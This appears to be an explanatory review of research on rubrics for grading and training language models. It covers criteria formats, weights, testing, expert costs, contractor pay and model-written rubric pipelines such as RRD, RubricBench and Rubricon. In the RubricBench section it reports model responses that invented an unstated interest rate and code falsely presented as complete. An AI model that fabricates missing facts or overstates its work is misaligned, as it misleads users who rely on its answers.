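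Extra criteria also make the existing ones count for less of the total score. If an author added five 1-point items on tone and layout to the chest-pain rubric, a polished reply that explained the warning sign and advised rest, but never mentioned an ambulance, would earn 9 points. A blunt reply that said to call an ambulance and explained why would earn 8.

The choice between yes-or-no verdicts and graded scales has had less testing. In an experiment in *Autorubric*, the verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it chose the right level only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. It also recognized only 14% of the responses that were too long.

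The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so nobody can tell whether the format or the subject made the difference. *Autorubric* recommends yes-or-no items where there is a defensible threshold and a few well-described levels where degrees matter. For example, a yes-or-no item suits "Tells the user to call emergency services", while levels suit the clarity of an explanation.

### Weights and penalties

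Weights let a rubric's author count some failures as more serious than others. One EvalGen user wanted this because some criteria could fail occasionally, while others had to pass every time. A large weight only partly meets that need, because it doesn't cap the score of a response that fails the criterion.

A rubric's author can set weights directly or estimate them from existing marks. *Autorubric* estimates them for 1,240 student chemistry answers, which came with total marks and verdicts on 27 criteria but no weights. A regression of the marks on the verdicts recovered weights close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three of the four questions. The teaching assistants presumably calculated the marks by adding up points, so the close fit doesn't prove that a weighted sum can reproduce an expert's overall impression. Running the same regression on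 overall ratings instead of exam marks would test that.

Setting precise weights may not be worth much effort, since removing the importance labels did not hurt the policy trained by Gunjal and colleagues. But models wrote those rubrics, so the result may not hold for weights that experts set.

Penalties need careful wording because a penalty criterion is "met" when the response has made an error. A reply that warns "don't assume this is indigestion" mentions indigestion without attributing the symptoms to it. *Autorubric*'s standard instructions therefore tell the verifier to apply a penalty only if the response makes the error, not if it warns against it. The balance between presence and absence criteria also matters, since a policy may learn to add content more readily than to avoid mistakes.

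### Testing a finished rubric

The easiest test is to read the rubric. Syracuse University's *evaluating rubrics* reprints a checklist by Stevens and Levi that teachers can use to check whether each dimension covers an important part of the work and whether the dimensions are clear and distinct. Reading can catch vague or overlapping items, but it can't show how the rubric works on real responses.

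The next step is to have two graders apply the rubric to the same responses and calculate kappa for each criterion. In another *Autorubric* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three research agents on 65 questions, using 931 expert-written criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage. Both ranked the agents in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only when Sonnet graded.

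Where agreement is poor, the author can reword the criterion or change how the verifier applies it. *Autorubric* sends each criterion in a separate request, lets the verifier answer that it cannot assess the criterion, and can supply graded examples balanced between passes and failures. Five such examples raised accuracy on the chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%. On the chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered accuracy slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-nano but raised it for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of verifier mattered much more, with accuracies of 60% for Gemini, 51% for GPT and 19% for Llama.

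Agreement between rubric authors is a more demanding test. Two experts independently write rubrics for the same prompt, and a verifier grades the same responses with both. Differences in wording are harmless if the two rubrics rank the responses similarly. If the rankings differ, the experts probably disagree about what matters, or one of them has left something out. Even close agreement doesn't show that the rubrics are valid, because two rubrics that only counted words would agree perfectly.

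A rubric for training also has to give responses a range of scores. Its author can test this by grading a set of responses and checking whether the totals bunch together, as they did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The set has to be varied. Qi and colleagues measured the spread of scores over four responses from one small model, and it was hardly better at identifying low-signal rubrics than flagging every rubric would have been, perhaps because the responses were too alike. A wide spread can also be noise. In the same experiment, it was the best available sign of ungrounded criteria, where the verifier has to guess. Grading each response several times shows how much of the spread comes from the verifier.

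The most direct test is whether the rubric ranks known better answers above known worse ones. That order has to come from outside the rubric, for example from clinicians who pick the best and worst of several responses, or from developers who compare the pass rates of a strong and a weak model. A rubric's author can also damage a good response in one respect, such as by deleting the advice to call an ambulance. The total score should then fall because of the criterion about emergency services. If another criterion accounts for the drop, or the total doesn't change, the author knows which item to rewrite. The better and worse answers should be about equally long, or a rubric that merely favours length may pass the test.

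## How much human effort does a good rubric take?

Published figures for the time spent on a single rubric range from about 18 minutes to several weeks. Much of that range comes from differences in the work being graded, since five requirements for a short clinical note take far less thought than 400 for replicating a research paper. The rest comes from some projects counting only the hours spent on criteria, while others also include time spent on the tasks, ideal answers and review.

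### Where the time goes

Rubric designers have to choose tasks, recruit and train experts, draft the criteria, often get a second independent draft and reconcile the two, test the rubric on real responses, and revise it as models improve.

Choosing tasks is slow partly because many are dropped. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria, and the finished benchmark kept 406 tasks. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) wanted an author of each machine-learning paper to help with the rubric for replicating it. They contacted 42 authors to find 20 who agreed.

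Experts in a field aren't necessarily good at writing criteria, so projects also test and train them. Contributors to *Xpertbench* (2026) had to pass an exam in their subject and then complete a trial task. For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), rubric writers needed 90% on a quiz about the guidelines and attended two 45-minute training sessions. The organizers then audited 10% of the finished work. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave investment bankers a full day of training on rubrics.

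People often do the task themselves before they draft a rubric for it. The bankers first produced the spreadsheet or slide deck they would have handed to a manager, which took five hours on average and up to 21. They then compared their work with an AI agent's attempt before writing criteria. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubiCap* that people find it harder to write criteria for an image caption than to write the caption.

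A second expert usually finds something the first one missed. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues had a reviewer go back and forth with the author until both approved the rubric, and a third expert made a final check. When Lau and colleagues asked bankers to criticize the same piece of work, the bankers found very different flaws. Committees struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics varied haphazardly between similar tasks.

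Trial grading needs responses of known quality, which people have to produce. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint files, annotators produced two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, ranging in quality from no progress upward. The researchers checked whether the rubrics gave each attempt the expected score and fixed the problems they found. Rubrics also need later revision, because once responses meet nearly every criterion, someone has to write harder criteria.

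### A costed example from clinical notes

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, April 2026) gives an unusually full account of the effort that rubrics take. It studies Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical program that turns the audio of a medical visit into updates to the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic.

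Two clinicians worked independently on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different configurations of the software, and picked the best and the worst. They then wrote weighted criteria, typically about five each, starting from a blank page or a pre-filled draft. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the chart already contained.

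A model then scored the two chosen notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. For example, the rubric would pass if the best note scored 75, 80 and 85 and the worst scored 40, 60 and 70, but it would fail if any of the worst note's scores were 76 instead.

The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and just over half passed (the paper reports 3,060 in one place and 3,108 in another). The work took 919 hours over five months, or 17.7 minutes for each passing rubric if 3,108 passed. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric.

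The time and cost per rubric depend heavily on which rubrics are counted. The final benchmark used only 1,646, two per case, and dividing the same 919 hours among those gives 33.5 minutes and about $56 each. The clinicians reported their own hours as weekly totals. These cover reading the cases, judging the notes, writing the criteria and reviewing the scores, but not the company's work in preparing the cases.

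On the finished rubrics, the best note outscored the worst by a median of 82.9 points out of 100. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rubric was accepted only if it separated those same two notes. This requirement may also have encouraged some trivial criteria. Clinicians said it was hard to get the two scores far enough apart, and one described the result as "a distinction without meaningful difference." They found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who said what. Half got faster with experience, and the other half reported no change.

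Canvas Medical has an interest in the results, since it gains if its software appears to improve and if cheap evaluation appears trustworthy. It paid for the clinicians' work, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors. The other five are clinicians who helped evaluate the notes and rubrics. The company has prepared the data for public release, which would let outsiders check both the software's improvement and the evaluation's reliability.

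### When the model's rubrics matched the clinicians'

The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric of four to six criteria for each case, using the same materials. The 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each. That figure covers computing but not the staff time spent on the instructions. These rubrics also did not have to pass the best-against-worst test.

Seven successive versions of Hyperscribe each wrote ten notes per case. The researchers ranked the ten notes by their scores under each rubric and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means two rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

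| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score of the notes | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly more with each other than with the model's. The model's rubrics reached the same level of agreement only at version 5, when Canvas Medical switched to newer underlying models and the notes improved sharply.

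Shah and colleagues attribute part of the change to what they call ceiling compression. From version 5 onward, at least a quarter of the notes received full marks and most of the rest came close. Small differences decided the ranking, so even two careful clinicians agreed less with each other. Compression alone should also have lowered agreement between clinicians and the model, but that agreement rose slightly, so the researchers conclude that the model's rubrics had improved as well.

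"Improved" is an odd word here, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and only the notes changed between versions. Perhaps o3's rubrics rank good notes better than they separate good notes from bad ones. On average across the table, about two-thirds of the shift came from the clinicians agreeing less with each other, and a third from the model agreeing more with the clinicians.

This matters when training on such rubrics because a policy early in training is likely to write responses of very uneven quality, which resembles the first four versions more than the last three. Shah and colleagues also warn that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasizing different clinical points. They recommend using model-written rubrics for broad, routine testing and keeping enough clinician-written rubrics to check them against.

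### Heavier rubrics

The rubrics in *PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in 2025, are at the labor-intensive extreme. Each one breaks the replication of a paper into a tree of requirements, and the 20 trees contain 8,316 gradable criteria, or about 416 per paper. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and an author of the replicated paper corrected it.

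Starace and colleagues variously describe the effort as multiple weeks per paper, several full days of an expert's time, and many tens of hours of labour. These can all be true, because the weeks are elapsed time from first reading to final approval. The days seem to refer to the main writer's time, and the hours to everyone's work on the rubric and an accompanying list of clarifications. The team also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

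The engineers spent some of this effort dividing requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, partly because small requirements are easier for a model to judge. Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable verifier would not need criteria divided so finely, so better verifiers could reduce the work of writing rubrics.

*BankerToolBench* has the largest reported total. Its 172 bankers worked more than 5,700 hours on 100 tasks, or more than 57 hours per task. That includes writing the requests, doing the work and grading AI agents' attempts, as well as review by several other bankers. It presumably also includes work on the many drafts that the project rejected. The criteria took "hundreds of hours", or between two and nine hours for each of the 100 rubrics.

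With an average of 150 criteria per rubric, that is roughly one to four minutes per criterion. The bankers worked from model-written drafts and from templates in which they only had to fill in a key figure. The clinicians took 17.7 minutes for about five criteria, or 3.5 minutes each. If "many tens of hours" means about 50, *PaperBench* rubrics took around seven minutes per criterion. These estimates are rough, but rubric length seems to explain much more of the difference in time than the difficulty of each criterion does.

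Six experts spent about 150 hours revising and cross-checking model-written rubric drafts for *PPT-Eval*. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) took auditors a little over 1,100 hours. A senior auditor wrote example rubrics, a model extended their structure to the remaining tasks, and certified accountants revised the resulting rubrics against several models' answers.

| Project | Reported effort | What it covers |
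|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 919 hours for 3,108 accepted rubrics | Reading cases, judging notes, writing and checking criteria |
| *PPT-Eval* | About 150 hours | Revising and cross-checking model-written drafts |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Just over 1,100 hours | Preparing tasks, correct answers and rubrics |
| Lau and colleagues | Over 5,700 hours for 100 tasks | Everything from the request to the final review |
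| Starace and colleagues | Many tens of hours per rubric | The rubric and the list of clarifications |

Dividing each total by the number of rubrics would not give comparable figures, because the auditors' hours include working out the correct answers, which the clinicians did not have to do, and the *PPT-Eval* hours start after a model has written the draft. Headcounts are even less informative, because a physician who wrote criteria for one evening counts the same as one who worked for months. HealthBench involved 262 physicians and *PRBench* 182 professionals. Wang and colleagues, who built *ProfBench*, say that expert rubric collections tend to be small because each task takes so long and suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

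### A break-even example

A clinician-written rubric costs $29.50, about as much as nine comparisons by the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents, which comes to $3.20 per comparison at $100 an hour.

Suppose a developer trains on one prompt in five passes through the data, and the policy writes eight new responses each time, for a total of 40 to grade. If people compared the responses in pairs, with each response in only one pair, a pass would need four comparisons and cost $12.80. The rubric would become cheaper in the third pass, when the total cost of the comparisons reached $38.40.

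But one comparison per response gives a very crude signal. Fully ranking eight responses can take 16 comparisons even in the most efficient order, costing about $51, so by that standard the rubric pays for itself in the first pass. The most expensive choice would be to have people apply the rubric. At the lawyers' median of 4.73 minutes per response, grading 40 would cost about $315, on top of the cost of writing the rubric.

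A model would normally do the grading, and the cost varies greatly with the length of the work. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the median cost of judging all the submissions for one programming task, typically 15, was $0.084. Grading the long reports in *DRBench Pro* (2026) cost an average of $0.27 each. The table scales these and other reported prices to 40 gradings.

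| Work to grade | Verifier | One grading | 40 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | GPT-5.4 | $0.006 | $0.22 |
| Long research report | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.27 | $11 |
| Banking files | Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $20 |
| Banking files | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.72 | $109 |
| Replication of a research paper | o3-mini, at March 2025 prices | $66 | $2,640 |

The verifier adds almost nothing to the $29.50 for short answers, but for complicated files it can cost more than a clinical rubric does. Human graders would cost far more still; experts needed tens of hours to grade one *PaperBench* replication. Used as a verifier on the banking files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost more than five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and was 89.5% accurate, compared with 88.2% for Gemini.

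The example mixes legal timings with clinical pay. The pay matters little, because if the same expert could do either job, the hourly rate cancels out and a rubric costs as much as 17.7 / 1.92, or about nine, comparisons at any wage. The timings matter more, because clinicians could probably compare two short notes faster than lawyers compare two legal documents, so a rubric would cost more than nine comparisons. Using the final benchmark's price of $56 per rubric raises the figure to about 17.

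The example also leaves out reward models. Developers rarely ask people to judge every response during training, and nine comparisons on one prompt also help a reward model grade responses to other prompts. The 40 gradings therefore show that a rubric takes less human effort than continuous human judging, which is a much easier baseline to beat than a reward model.

### Who writes the rubrics

AI developers often find experts through intermediaries. The best known is Mercor, a San Francisco Bay Area company founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform. It is valued at $10 billion, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, including astronomers, lawyers, investment bankers, comedians and poets.

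In 2026 Mercor's network had grown to more than 100,000 experts, and the company paid out over $4 million a day. These are Mercor's own figures, cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from AI developers is three to four times what the company can supply.

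Some of this work is rubric writing in the sense used here. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature from October whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project without being told which company's model she was helping to train. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

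According to the same feature, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. At the company's stated average of $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours a day, or roughly eight hours a week per person, so most of them probably work part-time. The totals also include other jobs, such as captioning videos and rating conversations, so the number of people who write rubrics must be smaller than 30,000.

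Pay depends mostly on the profession. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, $60 to $180 for finance experts and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS. Mint reports up to $150 for poets and $45 for a video editor. The industry average for AI trainers is $31. Research projects pay similar premiums. The recruitment platform Prolific's rates for *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, were $130 an hour for general practitioners and $30 for fact-checkers. At $130, the clinicians' 17.7 minutes would cost about $38 instead of $29.50.

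Rates also vary widely within a field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rate that each platform advertises. On December 4, 2026, the medians for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI, though the jobs may not be the same. Experts' ordinary fees can be higher still. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers hired through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers volunteering from large firms at $1,000.

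The hourly rate is a poor guide to how steady the work is. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. Such deadlines leave less time for the slower parts of rubric writing, such as reading several responses before settling on the criteria. Sudden cancellations also waste the experience workers have gained, and experience made half of the clinicians in Canvas Medical's study faster.

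## Can language models write the rubrics?

In the study of clinical notes, rubrics written by o3 cost about $0.02 each, compared with about $30 for a clinician's. Most of the training runs described so far used model-written rubrics, so these are clearly usable. Their quality depends mostly on what the model is given to read besides the prompt, and on whether the prompt contains a hidden difficulty that the model misses.

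### Writing from the prompt alone

The simplest method is to give a model the prompt and ask for a list of criteria. Sometimes the resulting rubric is worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this method on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in areas such as mathematics and code. GPT-4o picked the better response in 55.6% of pairs when it judged without a rubric, but in 42.9% when it used a rubric it had written from the prompt.

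One reason is that the criteria tend to be generic. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) describes a HealthBench question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric rewards specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby. Qwen3-14B's rubric rewards clear steps for arranging transport but doesn't list the steps.

Qwen3-14B also made a mistake that could do more damage in training. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points, so a response would lose 4 points for not downplaying the urgency. Errors like this may partly explain why physicians' responses scored an average of −0.035 on its rubrics but 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics.

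A model that writes criteria without a search engine is also limited to what it already knows, according to *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents.

Training results are mixed on whether language models can write useful rubrics. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a writing model fine-tuned with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in one step scored 0.006 lower than a model fine-tuned without rubrics. When Qwen3-32B first collected possible criteria and then consolidated them, the fine-tuned model scored 0.091 higher than the one without rubrics. In *RubricArmor* (2026), even rubrics produced by direct prompting slightly improved three policies on a test of general abilities.

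### Learning from answers and from other rubrics

A reference answer gives the rubric-writing model specific facts to turn into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained a better policy with rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers than with rubrics that any model they tried, including GPT-4o, wrote without them.

Another approach, used in *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is to give a model a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one people preferred. The model writes a rubric of hard rules, which come from explicit instructions such as a length limit, and principles, which describe less tangible qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair with this rubric, and the researchers discard it if the model picks the response people didn't prefer.

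This filter removes rubrics that contradict the label, but a rubric can agree with the label for a bad reason. For example, if the preferred response was also longer, a criterion rewarding detail would select it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the preference data and the models. *CDRRM* tries to reduce this risk by telling its rubric writer not to assume an answer is better because of its label.

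*QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts a strong model's response with one from the policy and puts the necessary knowledge into each criterion, so that the verifier doesn't have to supply it. Its example criterion requires a response to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding.

However, contrasting two responses reveals only how they differ. If both replies to the chest-pain question said to call an ambulance, the method might never produce a criterion for doing so. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore derives criteria from the instruction alone, after the model reasons about what the user needs and how a response could fail. It keeps essential requirements even when no available pair of responses differs on them.

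Existing expert rubrics can also serve as examples. For each new health question, Dhole's method finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set and shows the model the physicians' rubrics for them. In a test, a verifier scored a physician's response to each of 300 other questions, first using the generated rubric and then the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model saw no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with similar ones.

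These correlations are only indirect evidence about training, because they compare scores across different questions, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same question. The retrieved examples also made rubrics more repetitive. One rubric added points for advising transfer to a hospital and separately deducted points for failing to advise it.

### Training a model to write rubrics

A developer can also train a dedicated rubric writer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. Together they averaged 70.1% accuracy on preference benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the untrained model doing both jobs. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of better rubrics from that of better judging. When the trained pair chose responses for DPO, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, about 1 point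 more than with the best alternative judge.

Retrieval did better than training in Dhole's experiments. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on physicians' rubrics raised the correlation only from 0.426 to 0.457, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.331. The fine-tuned model's rubrics matched the physicians' wording fairly well, but they matched the meaning less well than the untrained model's rubrics did. Similar wording is apparently a poor target for training a model to write rubrics.

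### Splitting, filtering and merging

Shen and colleagues at Meta developed Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) to make generic criteria more specific. A model first drafts criteria after reading eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "Explains the warning signs" into one criterion for the aching arm and another for how long the tightness has lasted.

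RRD then discards any criterion that favours a much weaker model's responses over GPT-4o's, and any that largely repeats another. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

RRD also sets weights so that overlapping criteria don't count twice. Let w be the weights, μ how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and Σ the covariance of the criteria's errors. Under the theory's assumptions, the chance of choosing the worse response is at most

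exp(−(w·μ)² / (2 wᵀΣw)).

Adding a second, equally informative criterion doubles the exponent if its errors are independent of the first's, but doesn't help if its errors are identical. RRD estimates only Σ, because measuring μ would require preference labels. It then removes the correlations and gives equal weight to what remains.

Showing GPT-4o sample responses raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.9% to 66.8%, and RRD's splitting, filtering and weighting raised it further to 73.3%, so seeing responses mattered more than those steps. The source of the responses also mattered, since accuracy with RRD was only 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, and Gemini's responses may have helped simply by containing it.

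Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combine drafts from different models, since one model may notice a requirement that another misses. They then have a model compare two high-scoring responses and add criteria that only an exceptional response would meet. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics from each stage and tested it on two medical benchmarks:

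| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference response and written principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' drafts merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped, but the simplest rubrics produced most of the gain over the model's HealthBench score of 22.8 before training. Part of that gain was probably easy to achieve, because the starting model had not yet learned to act as an assistant. GPT-5.1 may also write better criteria unaided than GPT-4o did for Shen and colleagues.

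### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models' rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses, chosen from existing collections of human preferences to be hard cases. In some pairs, the prompt contained several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse response looked better because it was longer, neater or more confident. In still others, the choice depended on spotting flawed reasoning that a final answer could hide.

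Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their work. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria. Each model then judged the response pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
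|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Several judges were right about 58% of the time with their own rubrics and about 85% of the time with human ones. Each judge used the same procedure with both, so the gap of roughly 27 points must come from the criteria. The gap was widest on safety prompts, where accuracy was about 25% to 39% with the judges' own rubrics and about 90% with human ones.

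More computation didn't close the gap with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revision left Gemini's accuracy almost unchanged, at 58.2%. Gemini reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

The human criteria differed in kind from the model's, as one request for Java code shows. The user wanted a program that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, another database system, "to handle all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, so the human rubric requires a response to say so and to define which queries it will support. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all the cases and to use particular libraries that the user never mentioned. With the model's rubric, the judge rejected an honest partial solution and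 accepted code that was falsely presented as complete.

In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded responses that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3%. In both cases the model accepted the request as it stood, so sampling more rubrics would probably have repeated the mistake.

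Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that human annotators wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria the methods produced matched none of the annotators' criteria. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the annotators left out.

The way the rubrics were made may also explain part of the gap. The human annotators had instructions to look for unstated requirements, and each human rubric combined two people's work with a senior review. Even with human rubrics, some judges noticed that a response failed a mandatory criterion and chose it anyway.

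### Rubricon

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine several of these ideas in a pipeline that needs no preference labels and no training of the rubric writer. Its main signal is the gap in pass rates between a strong model and a weak one, here GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B:

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate.

For each prompt, the verifier judges five strong and three weak responses three times on every criterion. If the strong responses pass 12 of 15 judgments on a criterion and the weak ones pass 3 of 9, the criterion's edge, which is the difference between the two pass rates, is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. A criterion that every response passes has an edge of zero. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

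The table shows a rubric at each stage of the pipeline. The correlation measures how similarly the generated and expert-written rubrics rank responses from eight other models, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Step | What happens | Correlation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Select | The pipeline keeps the draft with the highest average edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
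| Fill gaps | It adds useful criteria from the other four drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check the prompt | It adds any explicit requirement still missing | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Probe for faults | A model writes a bad response that the rubric might miss, a reviewing model lists its faults, and these become criteria | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Probe for omissions | A model writes a response meant to meet every criterion, and the reviewing model lists what is missing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
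| Prune | The pipeline removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive response could meet | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round | It repeats the additions and the pruning | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Writing test responses and looking for what the rubric missed helped more than choosing the best draft. Pooling all five drafts without refining them gave a correlation of 0.402, but resulted in 103 criteria per prompt.

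One example concerns a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. After the additions, the rubric's correlation with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420. It then rose to 0.925 when the pipeline removed several criteria that began with "does not", such as not suggesting that the problem would resolve at home. Almost any response meets such criteria, even an evasive one. This is a selected example, and a correlation based on eight responses can change a lot when a few swap places.

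Rubricon's average correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the next best method. The average counts 28 tasks from *ProfBench* as much as 1,704 from HealthBench, but Rubricon had the highest correlation on all four benchmarks. A correlation of 0.428 is still modest, and means roughly that the generated and expert rubrics put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report how well two experts' rubrics would agree on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement remains.

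The pipeline also received some expert help, including a human-written response for each HealthBench prompt and experts' step-by-step reasoning for *PRBench*. Other expert material didn't help. Expert rubrics from other tasks brought no improvement, unlike in Dhole's experiments, perhaps because Rubricon's instructions were already detailed. When a model looked for faults by comparing responses with an expert's answer, it tended to turn that expert's particular choices into requirements.

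Another weakness of using the edge as a signal is that it assumes the stronger model's responses are better in the ways that matter. A criterion that merely rewards one of GPT-5.1's habits, such as writing at length, could also have a positive edge.

For the training test, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, with rubrics from either RRD or Rubricon. They then used the physicians' rubrics to score the trained models on 500 other prompts. The model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the one trained with RRD's and about 0.61 for the starting model. Rubricon's lead over RRD was similar when two other verifiers graded the same responses.

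### Why some studies find that models match experts

In the clinical-notes study, o3's rubrics matched the clinicians', though only on notes from the better versions of the software. *RubricBench* used very different tasks, which may explain its 27-point gap. A note about a medical visit nearly always needs the same things, such as the diagnosis and the treatment plan. *RubricBench* ranges from casual chat to code and includes requests that a good response should question or refuse.

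Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs that mislead judges, which is why some models scored below 50% without a rubric. RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.1% to 73.7% on a much larger collection of 10,200 human preferences, one of the sources for *RubricBench*. Model-written rubrics can therefore help on ordinary pairs. Even Rubricon was right only 59.8% of the time on *RubricBench*, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores.

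The studies also measured rubric quality differently. The clinical study compared o3's rubrics with those of individual clinicians, who agreed only moderately with one another, so matching them was a fairly low standard. *RubricBench* tested rubrics against people's preferences, which human rubrics predicted well. Together, the results suggest that models can write adequate criteria for routine requirements but often miss the unusual requirement that decides a hard case.

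It is unclear whether human-written or model-written rubrics are better for training, because few experiments compare them directly. Tkachenko and colleagues used the physicians' rubrics to find suitable training settings, but compared only policies trained on generated rubrics. Adding model-written criteria to human-written ones during training improved results, which suggests that the two complement each other but doesn't show which would work better alone.

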